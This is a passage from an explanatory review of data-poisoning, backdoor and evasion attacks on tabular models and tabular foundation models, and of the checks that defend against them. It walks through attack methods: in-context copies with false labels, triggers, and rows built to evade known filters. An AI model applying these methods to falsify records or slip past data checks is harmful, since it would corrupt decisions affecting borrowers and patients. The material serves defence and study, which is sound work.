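| Pleiter and colleagues, forest data | TabNet | 37 | Successful backdoor |
| Joe and colleagues, intensive care | Regression | At most about 85 | 98% success |
| Tajalli and colleagues, census income | Four models | About 260 | 83% to 99% success |
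| Kühlem and colleagues, car fraud, varied rows | LightGBM | 1,000 | Failed |

The count for intensive care assumes that the training data came from the same 21,139 records as in 2021. The upper figure could be much higher than 1,000 rows. If a trigger made of common values needed a 3% poison rate on a table as large as the forest data, the attacker would have to insert about 11,000 rows.

For backdoors, it still makes some sense to count poisoned rows rather than their percentage of the table, because extra genuine loans without the trigger don't contradict the invented ones. If a tree requires 100 rows per leaf, an attacker needs about 100 poisoned rows to give the trigger its own leaf, whether the table has 10,000 rows or a million. However, a larger table is more likely to contain genuine rows that match the trigger by chance. A model with a limited number of leaves may also use them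 all to separate larger groups, which reduces the total error more.

An experiment could settle this by keeping the number of poisoned rows fixed and adding genuine ones. The studies in the table mostly varied the amount of poison in a dataset of fixed size instead. Until someone runs that experiment on tabular data, a hospital or bank would learn more by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of its own model and counting how many poisoned rows that takes.

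## What changes when a model reads its example rows at the moment of prediction?

A tabular foundation model can use a false row in its next prediction, seconds after someone writes it, whereas a bank has to retrain a conventional model before a poisoned row can influence it. In the most direct experiment, one row with the wrong label reversed more than half of the correct predictions it targeted. Some ordinary tree-based models were just as vulnerable, so the new problem is mainly how soon a false row can affect predictions.

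### Predicting without training

The studies below all test versions of two models, TabPFN and TabICL. Their developers train them once, mostly on synthetic tables generated by random cause-and-effect models. This training teaches them to predict a missing label from labelled example rows, and their weights then stay fixed. To score a loan application, a bank gives the model the application and a set of past loans with known outcomes. These past loans are the context. The model returns a prediction in one pass, without training on the bank's data.

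Biloš, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models*, examined how the models get from the context to a prediction. They found that the second version of TabPFN behaves much like a weighted vote. In one late layer, the new row puts most of its weight on a handful of context rows, whose labels largely determine the prediction. Here is an invented example for an applicant who earns 40,000 and wants to borrow 12,000:

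| Past loan in the context | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Income 41,000, loan 12,000 | defaulted | 0.40 |
| Income 39,000, loan 13,000 | repaid | 0.25 |
| Income 44,000, loan 12,000 | defaulted | 0.20 |
| Income 90,000, loan 5,000 | repaid | 0.15 |

The weights for "defaulted" add up to 0.60, so the model predicts a default. The model computes these weights from a learned similarity, which can differ from the plain distance between two rows. When Biloš and colleagues forced the layer to weight every row equally, accuracy fell from 87% to 49%, about what the model would get by always choosing the most common label.

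TabICL turns each row into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and adjusts the embeddings in twelve further blocks that compare the rows. A simple rule reproduces most of its predictions. The rule averages the embeddings of each class and gives the new row the label of the class with the nearest average. It was right 85.4% of the time, compared with 86.4% for the full model. Applying TabPFN's kind of vote to TabICL gave only 47.0%, so the two models reach similar accuracy in quite different ways.

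### Frozen and live contexts

A frozen context is a set of rows that a bank picks once and uses for every prediction. A poisoned row has to get in before the bank fixes the set. A live context comes from a table that staff or software keep writing to, and the model reads the table again for each prediction. Suppose a bank employee wants to help a friend:

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The friend applies for a loan |
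| 10:01 | The employee copies the application into the table of past loans, with the outcome "repaid" |
| 10:02 | The model reads the table, including the copy, and approves the loan |
| 10:03 | The employee deletes the copy |

If the bank instead retrained a conventional model every three months, the employee would have to insert the copy before the last training run, perhaps before the friend had decided to apply. With the live context, the employee would still have to give the copy a false date, because a 36-month loan would not be repaid on the day of the application.

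*Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models*, by Adem Alparslan, describes three setups in which these models read their context at prediction time. A database can offer the model as a built-in function that works directly on its tables. An AI agent can assemble the context when someone asks in ordinary language for a prediction. A retrieval system can pick the most similar rows from a table that is too large for the model to read. Retrieval would always pick an exact copy of the row being predicted, because no other row can be more similar.

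Businesses can already get such software, but there is little evidence about whether banks or hospitals base decisions on it, with or without a live context. Alparslan cites a prediction function in Google's BigQuery database and a September 2026 announcement by SAP offering TabPFN to its customers. Biloš and colleagues work at Morgan Stanley, so at least one bank is studying these models. The banks that the ECB spoke to allowed no self-learning after deployment, and a live context would be hard to reconcile with that policy because each new row can change the next prediction.

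### One copy with the wrong label

Alparslan tested the simplest version of the employee's attack on version 2 of TabICL and version 3.5 of TabPFN, with at most 2,400 context rows. He used 30 public datasets, each with two possible outcomes and only numerical columns. Without an attack, both models ranked cases well on every dataset (an AUC of at least 0.8).

For each target row, the attack replaces one to five randomly chosen context rows with exact copies of the target that carry the wrong label. A control test makes the same replacements with the right label, so any difference between the two must come from the label. The success rate counts only targets the model predicted correctly before the attack, which left 1,307 for TabICL and 1,316 for TabPFN.

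The table gives the percentage of those predictions that flipped, averaged over all the datasets and then for the one named "credit".

| Copies | TabICL, all datasets | TabPFN, all datasets | TabICL, credit | TabPFN, credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53 | 65 | 3 | 15 |
| 2 | 79 | 90 | 20 | 39 |
| 3 | 94 | 97 | 90 | 73 |
| 4 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 98 |

One copy in 2,400 rows is a poison rate of 0.04%. Copies with the right label flipped almost no correct predictions, and a single such copy corrected 79% of TabICL's original mistakes and 84% of TabPFN's. The average AUC on the other test rows barely changed.

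The credit results are less alarming when the attacker adds only one copy, but that is little reassurance, because an attacker who can write one row can usually write four. The results also come from only about 40 targets, so the 3% is a single flipped prediction. It isn't clear why the credit predictions were harder to flip. One possible reason is that loan outcomes are hard to predict, so a model might sensibly give less weight to any one past loan. But on another dataset where both models had nearly as low an AUC, one copy flipped 72% of TabICL's predictions and all of TabPFN's.

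One copy also flipped 55% and 63% of the targets in a dataset of card transactions. Those figures are weak evidence about hiding fraud, since at most five of the targets were fraudulent. Most of the flips made the model label a legitimate transaction as fraud, which would inconvenience a customer without earning a thief any money.

The best protection was a genuine past case identical to the target. Seventeen target rows had at least one exact duplicate with the right label in the context, and a single false copy did not flip the prediction for any of them. Few borrowers have an exact duplicate, though, especially when the table records incomes and balances to the nearest euro.

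### How one copy wins the vote

TabPFN 3.5 ends with a weighted vote, so Alparslan could read each row's weight directly. He expected the copies to receive more than half of the weight whenever they flipped a prediction. A single copy received only 31% on average, yet the prediction still flipped.

This happens because the copy also increases the new row's weight on genuine rows with the wrong label. The table shows the average vote for predictions that one copy flipped. Its middle column is a hypothetical calculation in which the copy gets 31% of the vote and the other rows share the rest in their original proportions.

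| Share of the vote | Before the attack | If the copy added only its own vote | Measured with the copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The copy | – | 31% | 31% |
| Genuine rows with the wrong label | 11% | 8% | 45% |
| Rows with the right label | 89% | 61% | 23% |

The wrong label won with 76% of the vote. It would have received 39% and lost if the copy had only added its own weight, but the weight of the genuine rows with that label also rose about fourfold. This is possible because the rows pass through 24 blocks before the vote, and in each block the new row takes in information from the context, including the labels. A false label can therefore change which rows count as similar before the votes are added up. The experiment doesn't show whether the representation of the new row changes, those of the context rows, or both.

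With three copies, the attack relies less on this effect. The copies alone receive 72% of the vote on average, and the right label gets 4%. The model is then wrong with high confidence, so a rule that sends only borderline cases to a loan officer wouldn't help.

In TabICL, the copy rotates the new row's embedding closer to the wrong class. The rotation is roughly 39 degrees in the predictions that one copy flips. Before the attack, about one of the 25 nearest genuine rows belonged to that class, and afterwards about 21 did. The average of the wrong class hardly moves, because the copy is only one of hundreds of rows in it.

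The nearest-average rule describes this only roughly. In about a quarter of the predictions that one copy flipped, the row's embedding was still closer to the average of the right class, because TabICL's final step uses the whole embedding, not just its angle to the two class averages.

### The same copy in trained models

Alparslan also trained three conventional models on the same poisoned rows, using the default settings of common software packages. The table shows AUC without an attack and the percentage of predictions that flipped.

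| Model | AUC | One copy | Three copies | One copy, credit | Three copies, credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.922 | 98.7 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| CatBoost | 0.930 | 52 | 93 | 20 | 85 |
| Logistic regression | 0.885 | 1.8 | 5 | 3 | 3 |

The random forest's settings explain its result. It has 100 trees, each trained on n rows drawn with replacement from a table of n rows. The chance that a tree's sample includes the copy is 1 − (1 − 1/n)^n, or about 63%. The software keeps splitting each tree until every leaf contains only one label. If a tree was trained on the copy, the target lands in the same leaf, because its values are identical, and gets the wrong label. On average, about 63 of the 100 trees therefore vote for the attacker's label, and the count is nearly always a majority. A bank that required at least 100 loans in every leaf would largely remove this weakness.

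Logistic regression hardly reacts to any one row because it fits the same few weights to all 2,400. But it was also the least accurate of the five models without an attack.

On average, CatBoost's predictions flip about as often as TabICL's, but on different datasets. On two datasets, one copy flipped more than half of CatBoost's predictions and almost none of TabPFN's or TabICL's. On two others, it flipped at least half of TabPFN's and TabICL's predictions and at most a quarter of CatBoost's. Alparslan also picked datasets on which the foundation models do well, so these averages can't be used to rank the models by security.

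He concludes that the foundation models draw sound inferences from forged evidence. Their predictions shift toward the copy's label, shift further with more copies, and shift less when genuine duplicates contradict the copy. His conclusion is persuasive where identical cases almost always have the same outcome. It is less persuasive for loans, because two borrowers with identical records can easily have different outcomes, so one repaid loan should shift a confident prediction only a little. One copy flipped most predictions on the dataset where both models had an AUC of about 0.85, which suggests that they sometimes give a single row too much weight, unless the dataset's outcomes follow a strict pattern that the models haven't learned.

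### Checking for duplicates

In this experiment, the bank catches every copy by searching the context before each prediction for rows whose features all match the new row. It has to do this for every application because it doesn't know which one an attacker might target.

Without an attack, the check raised an alarm for 2% of test rows on average, but the rate was 29% on a mammography dataset with many identical rows and close to zero on the credit data. An alarm therefore justifies reviewing a record but not accusing anyone, because a returning customer whose details haven't changed could easily cause one.

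The employee can get around the check by changing the copy slightly, for example by writing an income of 40,001 where the friend's application gives 40,000. Alparslan didn't test how well near-copies work, though a difference of one euro seems unlikely to change the output of TabPFN or TabICL much. A bank could also look for rows that are merely close, but it would have to decide how close is suspicious, and the context is supposed to contain similar borrowers. A more skilled attacker might build a row that looks different in the table but has a similar embedding, which would require knowledge of the model.

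### Ten rows with a trigger, or only genuine rows

The copying attack requires the attacker to know the target in advance. An attacker who wants to help many future records can instead put a backdoor in the context. *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (Nassiri, Challa and colleagues, 2026) tests this on two datasets of network traffic, with 2,000 context rows each. The trigger sets some columns to ten standard deviations above their average, and the poisoned rows carry the label "benign".

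On the first dataset, ten poisoned rows led TabPFN 2.5 to pass 95.9% of malicious records carrying the trigger as benign, and TabICL to pass 99.7%. On the second dataset, the rates were 100% and 99.7%. Accuracy on ordinary traffic stayed above 99%, even when the attacker controlled a fifth of the context. The trigger value was so far from the average that a range check would probably catch it, so the result shows that the models learn a trigger readily, but not that a bank would miss it.

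Nassiri and colleagues included an XGBoost model trained on clean data to check that the trigger alone doesn't make malicious traffic look benign. It never did, but because the model's training data contained no poisoned rows, this isn't evidence that XGBoost resists backdoors. When other researchers trained XGBoost on poisoned rows, it learned backdoors easily.

Nassiri and colleagues also tested a more limited attacker, who can choose which genuine, correctly labelled rows go into the context but can't alter any. Such a choice arises because the models can't read a very large table whole, so someone has to pick a sample. The attacker filled up to 20% of the context with the rows closest to the opposite class, to try to blur the boundary between the classes. This had no clear effect. On the first dataset, TabPFN's accuracy went from 99.8% to 99.6% and TabICL's stayed at about 99.7%. Even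 the test rows nearest to the boundary showed no consistent decline.

The null result may not extend to loans. The two kinds of traffic were so easy to separate that all three models scored above 99%, whereas good and bad borrowers overlap heavily. The attack also measured closeness before putting the columns on a common scale, so a column with values in the millions could outweigh one with values between 0 and 1, and the rows it picked may not have been near the models' decision boundaries. Nassiri and colleagues limit the finding to this one way of choosing rows.

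### Corrupting the whole context

Biloš and colleagues tried to lower overall accuracy. They designed changes to the context meant to disrupt how each model predicts, and tested them on 24 datasets. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, including for Mitra, a third tabular foundation model.

| Change to the context | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip the labels of the most central rows | −3.7 | −3.3 | −2.8 |
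| Add wrong labels at the centre of a class | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.3 |
| Replace each value with its rank in the column | −8.0 | −10.1 | −0.4 |

These losses are small compared with the effect of one copied row on its target. A false row at the centre of a class is near many rows but identical to none, so it rarely decides a prediction. A saboteur would need to do much more to lower accuracy by several points, and a drop that large would be easier to notice than one flipped loan decision.

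Ranking did the most damage of the three. It turns incomes of 20,000, 21,000 and 150,000 into 1, 2 and 3, which keeps their order but loses the large gap. A careless change to the bank's software could do this. Ranking barely affected Mitra because it already converts columns into a form based on rank, so developers could probably protect the other models in a similar way. A conventional neural network retrained on the same corrupted data lost much less accuracy from ranking than TabPFN and TabICL did, which suggests that the weakness comes partly from how those two models read the context.

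### Altered applications and a protective context

A clean context doesn't prevent evasion. *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) left the context unchanged and altered the rows to be judged. It used CAA, the combined gradient and genetic attack that satisfies the rules between columns. The attacker has full access to the model and its context. The figures below are the percentage of positive cases that each model catches. For the Lending Club loans, positive cases are the applications that the model should refuse.

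| Model | Loans, before | Loans, after | Intensive care, before | Intensive care, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | 59.7 | 9.0 | 70.7 | 30.8 |
| TabICL | 59.6 | 10.2 | 75.5 | 30.5 |
| XGBoost | 67.9 | 10.3 | 80.4 | 35.7 |
| Random forest | 64.6 | 27.5 | 49.3 | 11.0 |
| STG (neural network) | 66.0 | 52.6 | 77.6 | 63.6 |

The foundation models do about as badly as XGBoost on both datasets. The XGBoost result also matters because most tests with rule-abiding attacks had left out boosted trees. It suggests that a lender using boosted trees has little reason to feel safe, at least against an attacker who can obtain thousands of scores.

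Keeping the context secret helps somewhat. When the attacker built the altered loans using a different sample of 10,000 past loans, TabPFN caught 32.6% of the bad loans, compared with 9.2% when the attacker had the exact context. But altered loans built against VIME, a conventional neural network, cut TabPFN's rate to 9.9% without the attacker using TabPFN. Attackers can also use foundation models as substitutes for the model they are targeting. Altered loans built against TabPFN lowered XGBoost's rate from 67.9% to 32.7%, and the attacker didn't have to train a model to make them.

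Djilani and colleagues then used the context as a defence, without changing the model's weights:

1. Split the context into five parts.
2. Attack the rows in one part, using the other four as the context.
3. Put the altered rows into the context with their correct labels.
4. Repeat for each part, for up to 20 rounds. Each attack starts from the original rows, so that the changes don't build up.

The example rows then include altered bad loans labelled as bad. Under attack, TabPFN's rate on the loans rose from 9.0% to 41.2%, and TabICL's from 10.2% to 39.6%. On the intensive-care data, TabPFN's rate rose to 51.5% and TabICL's to 54.7%. Performance on unaltered records barely changed. Adjusting the model's weights instead, as in ordinary adversarial training, raised TabPFN's rate on the loans only to 12.0%.

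The researchers built and tested the defence with the same attack. When they built it with a faster, weaker one, TabPFN caught only 14.7% of the bad loans under the full attack. Some conventional neural networks also did better than TabPFN on the loans after adversarial training, with TabTransformer reaching 69.9%. The defence suits a frozen context best, because a bank with a live one would have to keep generating altered rows as new loans arrived. Djilani and colleagues think it could also help against poisoned context rows, but they didn't test that.

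## Can checks on the data find inserted entries?

Checks on the data catch careless false entries well, but often miss rows designed to look ordinary. In one test on two tables, a popular outlier detector found none of 9,816 poisoned rows. A check can compare a row with fixed rules, with other rows, with an outside source, or with its effect on a model. Checks against outside sources are the hardest to evade, but also the slowest and most expensive.

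### Fixed rules

The simplest checks use only the row itself. A type check rejects the word "forty" in a column of numbers, and a range check rejects a heart rate of 900. A cross-field check compares columns, for example by recomputing a loan's instalment from the other columns or rejecting a loan whose repayment date comes before its start date. Purely arithmetic rules rarely reject a correct row, and staff can see at once why a row failed.

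Whether a range check catches inserted entries depends on where its limits come from. Suppose an attacker uses Tabdoor's out-of-range trigger, an income of 165,000 when no genuine one exceeds 150,000. If the bank's software takes its limit from the largest value in the poisoned table, the limit will be 165,000 and every poisoned row will pass. The bank has to set its limits from older data or from knowledge of its customers. Even then, a limit as high as 10 million would let the trigger through.

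No fixed rule would stop the dishonest employee's 40 invented boat loans, because each one has a valid purpose, a valid term and a correct instalment.

### Other rows

Outlier detectors flag rows that are unlike the rest. Isolation Forest repeatedly splits the table at random values of random columns, and flags a row if it ends up alone after few splits. DBSCAN groups rows that have enough close neighbours and treats the leftovers as outliers. Tajalli and colleagues ran both on two tables in which their attack, CatBack, had poisoned 2% of the rows.

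| | Census income | Forest types |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned rows | 520 | 9,296 |
| Isolation Forest: poisoned rows found | 0 | 0 |
| Isolation Forest: genuine rows flagged | 520 | 9,296 |
| DBSCAN: poisoned rows found | 94 | 2,123 |
| DBSCAN: genuine rows flagged | 14,204 | 63,079 |

Isolation Forest found no poisoned rows in either table, whereas flagging 2% of the rows at random would have found about 10 in the first and 186 in the second. This suggests that the poisoned rows looked more ordinary than the genuine ones, which makes sense because CatBack pulls values towards the most common ones. DBSCAN flagged 56% of the genuine census rows but only 18% of the poisoned ones. It did slightly better than chance on the forest data, but 97% of the rows it flagged were genuine.

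A label-consistency check compares a row's outcome with the outcomes of similar rows. It suits problems where similar cases nearly always have the same outcome, which isn't true of loans. For example, 60 of the 200 loans to self-employed borrowers defaulted. If an employee changed 21 of those defaults to "repaid", the false labels would match the majority of the group. A check that flags any row whose label differs from its neighbours' would miss them and flag the 39 genuine defaults that remain.

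Comparing totals works better here. The recorded default rate has dropped from 30% to 19.5%, and with 200 loans, chance alone would usually move it by only about three points. The bank would learn that something had changed, but not which rows to correct. With only 20 loans, chance could easily explain a drop of that size.

Near-duplicates with conflicting labels are a more specific warning sign, but the bank has to decide how similar two records must be to count as suspicious, as with the duplicate check for tabular foundation models.

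### An outside source

A bank can check an income with the employer, an account with a credit bureau, or its own payment records to see whether it paid out a loan. A hospital can repeat a blood test. These checks test whether an entry is true, so an invented loan fails them even if it looks ordinary.

A million rows are too many to verify this way, but checking a random sample will probably find at least one entry from a large group of false ones. If the bank traces 5% of its past loans to actual payments, the chance of missing all 40 invented boat loans is 0.95^40, or about 13%. At 10%, it falls to 1.5%. Finding one false loan can also help investigators find the others, through the employee who entered it or the values it shares with them. Sampling is much less effective against an attacker who needs only one row, since a 5% sample would miss that row 95% of the time.

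An outside source used to check an entry has to be independent of the person who made it. A payslip from the broker who typed in the income proves little, and a credit bureau's records won't reveal that an account is false if an accomplice reported it to the bureau. Some fields, such as a patient's description of pain, have no outside source. A repeat test can also come too late, because a patient's potassium today doesn't show what it was last March. If accomplices really borrow and repay, every outside source will confirm their loans.

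### The effect on a model

Some checks ignore how a row looks and measure what it does. Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, works like this:

1. Set aside some rows to use as a test set, ideally ones the bank trusts.
2. Train a model on a small sample of the other rows and count its mistakes on the test set.
3. Add the row under suspicion, train again and count again.
4. Repeat with several samples, and reject the row if it makes the model noticeably worse on average.

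RONI comes from spam filtering, where a single email containing every word in the dictionary can do visible damage. Jagielski and colleagues point out that it doesn't suit problems where each row has only a small effect. The broker, for example, needed 101 false repaid loans to bring a group's default rate below 20%. Adding any one of them to the clean data moves the rate from 30% to 29.9%, which changes no decision, so RONI would accept all 101. RONI would also miss a backdoor, because no row in the test set carries the trigger.

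TRIM, the defence that Jagielski and colleagues designed for linear regression, judges all the rows together. The user has to tell it how many rows the attacker inserted. If the table has N rows and p of them are false, TRIM does the following:

1. Fit a model to a random N − p rows.
2. Measure that model's error on all N rows.
3. Keep the N − p rows with the smallest errors and fit the model again.
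4. Repeat until the error on the kept rows stops changing.

Take the five clean points from (1,1) to (5,5), with an inserted row at (5,0). Suppose TRIM happens to start without (1,1):

| Row | Error in round 1 (slope 0.12) | Error in round 2 (slope 1) |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1) | 1.47 | 0 |
| (2,2) | 0.59 | 0 |
| (3,3) | 0.29 | 0 |
| (4,4) | 1.18 | 0 |
| (5,5) | 2.06 | 0 |
| (5,0), inserted | 2.94 | 5 |

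From five of the six possible starts, the inserted row at (5,0) has the largest error in round 1, so TRIM drops it and recovers the true line. If the inserted row is at (10,0) instead, TRIM finds it from only one start in six, because a row that far out pulls the line so close to itself that a genuine row has the largest error. A range check would stop (10,0) but not (5,0), so using both checks works better here than using either alone.

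Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM, RONI and two older methods for handling accidental errors against their strongest attacks. Of the older methods, Huber regression gives large errors less influence, and RANSAC fits models to random samples and looks for one that fits most rows. The table shows the results for ridge regression on house prices.

| Defence | Error, as a multiple of the clean model's |
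|---|---|
| None | 60 |
| Huber regression | 198 |
| RONI | 71 |
| RANSAC | 4.7 |
| TRIM | within 1% of the clean model |

TRIM also stayed within 1% of the clean model's error on the drug-dose and loan data. It was the fastest method, taking 0.02 seconds on the house data compared with nearly 16 seconds for RONI. Two of the other defences gave worse results than no defence. Methods built to remove accidental outliers didn't isolate the inserted rows because those rows closely resembled genuine ones.

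The experiment was easier for TRIM than real use would be, because a real bank doesn't know how many rows an attacker inserted. TRIM also has a mathematical guarantee. With 400 clean rows and 80 inserted ones, the best solution to TRIM's problem fits some set of 320 clean rows with an error at most 1.25 times the clean model's training loss, whatever rows the attacker picks. The guarantee doesn't cover the other 80 clean rows, which could be the bank's most unusual borrowers, and TRIM doesn't always find the best solution.

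Applying TRIM's central idea to a decision tree could remove genuine records and leave the invented ones. In the boat-loan backdoor, the tree put the 40 invented loans in their own leaf and predicted a default rate of 0%, so their error was zero. It predicted a 40% rate for the neighbouring leaf, so the 80 genuine defaults there had large errors. If a bank used that tree to discard the 40 worst-fitting rows, it would keep every invented loan and delete half of those genuine defaults. Jagielski and colleagues tested TRIM only on linear models.

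### A separate cluster inside a network

A neural network turns each row into a list of internal numbers, called activations, before it makes a prediction. If the network has learned a trigger, rows with the trigger may produce activations unlike those of other rows with the same label. To find such rows, the spectral signatures method collects the activations from one layer, finds the direction in which they vary most, and scores each row by how far it lies along that direction.

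Here is an invented example with two activations and five rows labelled "repaid":

| Row | First activation | Second activation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Genuine | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Genuine | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.16 |
| Genuine | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.26 |
| Poisoned | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.64 |

The second activation varies far more than the first, so the score is the second activation's distance from its average of 0.26. The poisoned row stands out even though its first activation is exactly average.

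### How the methods did against backdoors in tables

Pleiter et al. and Tajalli et al. both tested their own attacks against defenses developed for images. Some of these defenses inspect or repair a trained model without examining the training rows.

| Method | How it works | Against Tabdoor | Against CatBack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Scores rows by their activations | Mostly separated the poisoned rows | Failed in more than three-quarters of cases |
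| Trigger search | Looks for a small change that gives almost every row the same label | Couldn't reliably tell a trigger from an important column | Flagged no backdoored model |
| Beatrix | Looks for unusual correlations between activations | – | Flagged no backdoored model |
| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that clean rows barely use, then retrains on clean rows | Cut the success rate from 99.7% to 4.2% | Cut it to about 25% or less in 3 of 10 tests |

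Spectral signatures did best against Tabdoor, where Pleiter and colleagues tested the method on TabNet. It failed on the physics data when the trigger was made of common values. Those values already pushed a clean model towards the attacker's label, so the poisoned rows were unlikely to produce unusual activations. CatBack was harder to detect, even though the researchers gave the detector the true poison rate. The detector worked mostly on the small bank-marketing dataset, where the trigger needed larger changes.

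Trigger search makes sense for images because a few pixels shouldn't determine a model's output, but in tables a single column is often a legitimate basis for the prediction. When Pleiter and colleagues changed only the lender's risk grade in the loan data, a clean model gave more than 90% of borrowers the same label. A trigger search would flag that grade as a likely backdoor and could easily miss a real trigger that needs two columns at once.

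Some of CatBack's apparent successes come from a flaw in the tests. Neural Cleanse, the trigger search used on CatBack, measures the smallest change that leads to each label and looks for a label whose change is unusually small. Suppose "repaid" takes a change of 2 and "defaulted" a change of 10. The median is 6, and both labels are 4 away from it, so the typical distance is also 4. The method divides each label's distance by 1.4826 times the typical distance, which gives a score of 0.67. With only two labels, the score is 0.67 whatever the sizes of the changes, so it can never reach the alarm threshold of 2.

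Four of the five datasets have two labels, and nearly all of their Neural Cleanse scores are about 0.67. Even an obvious backdoor would have scored the same, so these scores don't show that CatBack is stealthy, although Tajalli and colleagues read them that way. Most of the Beatrix results are −0.39 on a logarithmic scale, which is the logarithm of 0.67, so the same arithmetic is probably responsible. The forest data, with seven labels, was a fairer test, and Neural Cleanse still missed the backdoor. A clean TabNet scored 1.91 and the backdoored one 0.005.

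Fine-Pruning can remove a backdoor, but it is hard to know when to stop pruning. In the Tabdoor test, the researchers had to cut half of the output neurons in the pruned layers to remove the backdoor from an FT-Transformer, which lowered accuracy from 95.4% to 70.2%. Retraining on 20,000 clean rows brought it back to 92.1%. The researchers could see the attack's success rate fall as they pruned, but a bank can't measure that rate without knowing the trigger. Against CatBack, Fine-Pruning worked well in three tests, all with FT-Transformer on datasets with two labels. In the other seven tests, the attack still succeeded at least 64% of the time.

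None of these network methods applies directly to boosted trees, which have no neurons to inspect or prune. A bank could train a neural network on the same table, use it to find suspicious rows, and then train XGBoost on the rest. Neither study tested this. It might work poorly, because the rows found using a network aren't necessarily the ones that cause errors in a tree model.

### Ten thousand alarms, 95 of them real

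Suppose 100 of a bank's million training rows are false, and a check catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging only 1% of the genuine rows. That check would perform much better than any in the tests on CatBack.

| | Rows | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| False | 100 | 95 |
| Genuine | 999,900 | 9,999 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,094 |

Fewer than one alarm in 100 points to an inserted row. If each row takes ten minutes to review, checking all the alarms would take one person about 42 weeks. A reviewer who sees more than 100 genuine rows for every inserted one may also start to approve them without much thought.

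A second check helps if it makes different mistakes. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are unrelated to the first check's, about 190 rows fail both, of which 90 are inserted and 100 are genuine. But the mistakes are usually related. Most outlier detectors will flag a borrower with an unusual income, for example. If the second check flags 30% of the genuine rows the first flagged, about 3,000 false alarms remain.

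The bank could also set the check to flag fewer rows. If it then caught only 60% of the false rows but wrongly flagged just one genuine row in 10,000, it would raise 160 alarms, 60 of them real. Removing those 60 rows may stop a backdoor that needs 100 rows to form its own leaf, but an attack that needs only one row might still work.

### An attacker who knows the filter

All of these figures assume that the attacker doesn't respond to the check. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, designed attacks for filters that the attacker knows. They considered five, which remove the rows that are:

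- far from the average of their class;
- far from that average along the line joining the two classes' averages;
- badly fitted by a first model;
- inconsistent with the main patterns of correlation in the data;
- far from their fifth-nearest neighbour.

An attacker can easily get past the last filter with copies. If six inserted rows are identical, each has five neighbours at a distance of zero, so the filter scores them all as normal, however strange their values are. If a few copies can't get past a filter, the attacker adds its limit as a constraint on the search for rows. In one of the attacks, the attacker first picks a bad model and then looks for rows that would lead training to it. Those rows can fit the bad model well, so removing rows with large errors doesn't help.

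Koh and colleagues raised a linear model's error from 3% to 24% on spam emails and from 12% to 29% on film reviews by adding 3% poisoned data, despite the filters. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) argues that such filters assume poisoned rows lie far from clean ones, and that stronger attacks defeat the filters by violating that assumption.

An attacker can evade a check with a small change. To hide Tabdoor from spectral signatures, Pleiter and colleagues built its trigger from the most common values among rows with the target label instead of the most common values in the whole table. Spectral signatures then mostly failed to separate poisoned rows from clean ones. In the forest data, the poisoned rows still formed a visible group, but so did some clean rows with another label, and a defender couldn't easily have known which group to delete.

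Filters still stop attackers who ignore them, since none of the older attacks that Koh and colleagues tried got past the five filters. The successful attacker also knew a lot, including the clean training data, the test set and the details of the bank's training procedure. An outside broker would know much less.

Each further check also limits the attacker's options. Koh and colleagues show that two distinct points are enough for an effective attack on some linear models. With 10,000 clean rows and 3% poison, the attacker would insert 300 rows containing only two distinct sets of values, which a search for duplicates would find. The attacker could vary the copies, but they would then lie further apart, and the nearest-neighbour filter would be more likely to flag them. In a loan table, each varied copy would also need a correct instalment.

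Even a check that misses some inserted rows forces the attacker to insert more. If a backdoor needs 100 surviving rows and a check removes 60% of those inserted, the attacker has to insert 250. If it removes 95%, they have to insert 2,000, and a sudden batch of 2,000 similar boat loans is hard to explain. But this applies only to rows that the check can catch. When accomplices take out real loans and repay them, extra checks of this kind mostly add false alarms.

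### Unusual people look like false entries

Deleting every flagged row without review can do more harm than the attack. Suppose a hospital has 100,000 records, 200 of them from patients with a rare disease that causes extreme blood values. An outlier filter deletes 1,000 records, including 150 of those 200. The hospital has lost 1% of its data but 75% of its examples of the disease. Overall accuracy would hardly change, so the usual tests might not reveal that the model now performs poorly on these patients.

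The same problem affects fraud models, because frauds are often outliers. In the FraudBench experiments, clipping extreme values made fraud detection worse for a similar reason.

Tajalli and colleagues tested spectral signatures on CatBack, following the method's usual practice of removing 1.5 times as many rows as the attacker had poisoned. At a 2% poison rate, this deletes 3% of the table, so at least a third of the deleted rows are genuine even if the method finds every poisoned one. In most cases the scores also looked alike for every label, so the method deleted genuine rows across the whole table and made the model less accurate on clean data.

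Deleting unusual rows can even make the next attack easier. The broker needed 101 false records of repaid loans to outweigh the bank's 200 past loans to self-employed borrowers. If a filter has already removed half of the defaults and half of the repaid loans among those 200 as outliers, the broker needs only 51. A bank can limit this risk by holding flagged rows for review and counting how many it removes from each group of borrowers. A filter that removes 1% of all loans may remove 50% of one group's, and an attacker then needs fewer false records to change the model's decisions about that group.

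## Can a model be trained so that false entries matter less?

Training can make false entries matter less, but it usually protects only against the kinds of falsification developers planned for. In one test on card fraud, training on altered transactions prevented a drop in performance of about 30% but lowered performance on ordinary data by 4% to 7%. To defend against poisoning, developers can split the training rows among many separate models, which can guarantee that a few inserted rows won't change a decision. This can reduce accuracy a lot, and the best published figures for the guarantee come from tests on images.

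### Attack, retrain, repeat

Adversarial training is a loop. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, describe a version for neural networks:

1. Take 32 training examples.
2. Alter 16 of them to mislead the network as it currently stands, and keep their correct labels.
3. Train the network for one step on all 32, giving the altered ones less weight.
4. Repeat with the next 32.

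The attack has to run again in every round because each training step changes the network. Altered entries that fooled an earlier version may not fool the current one, which may have new weaknesses.

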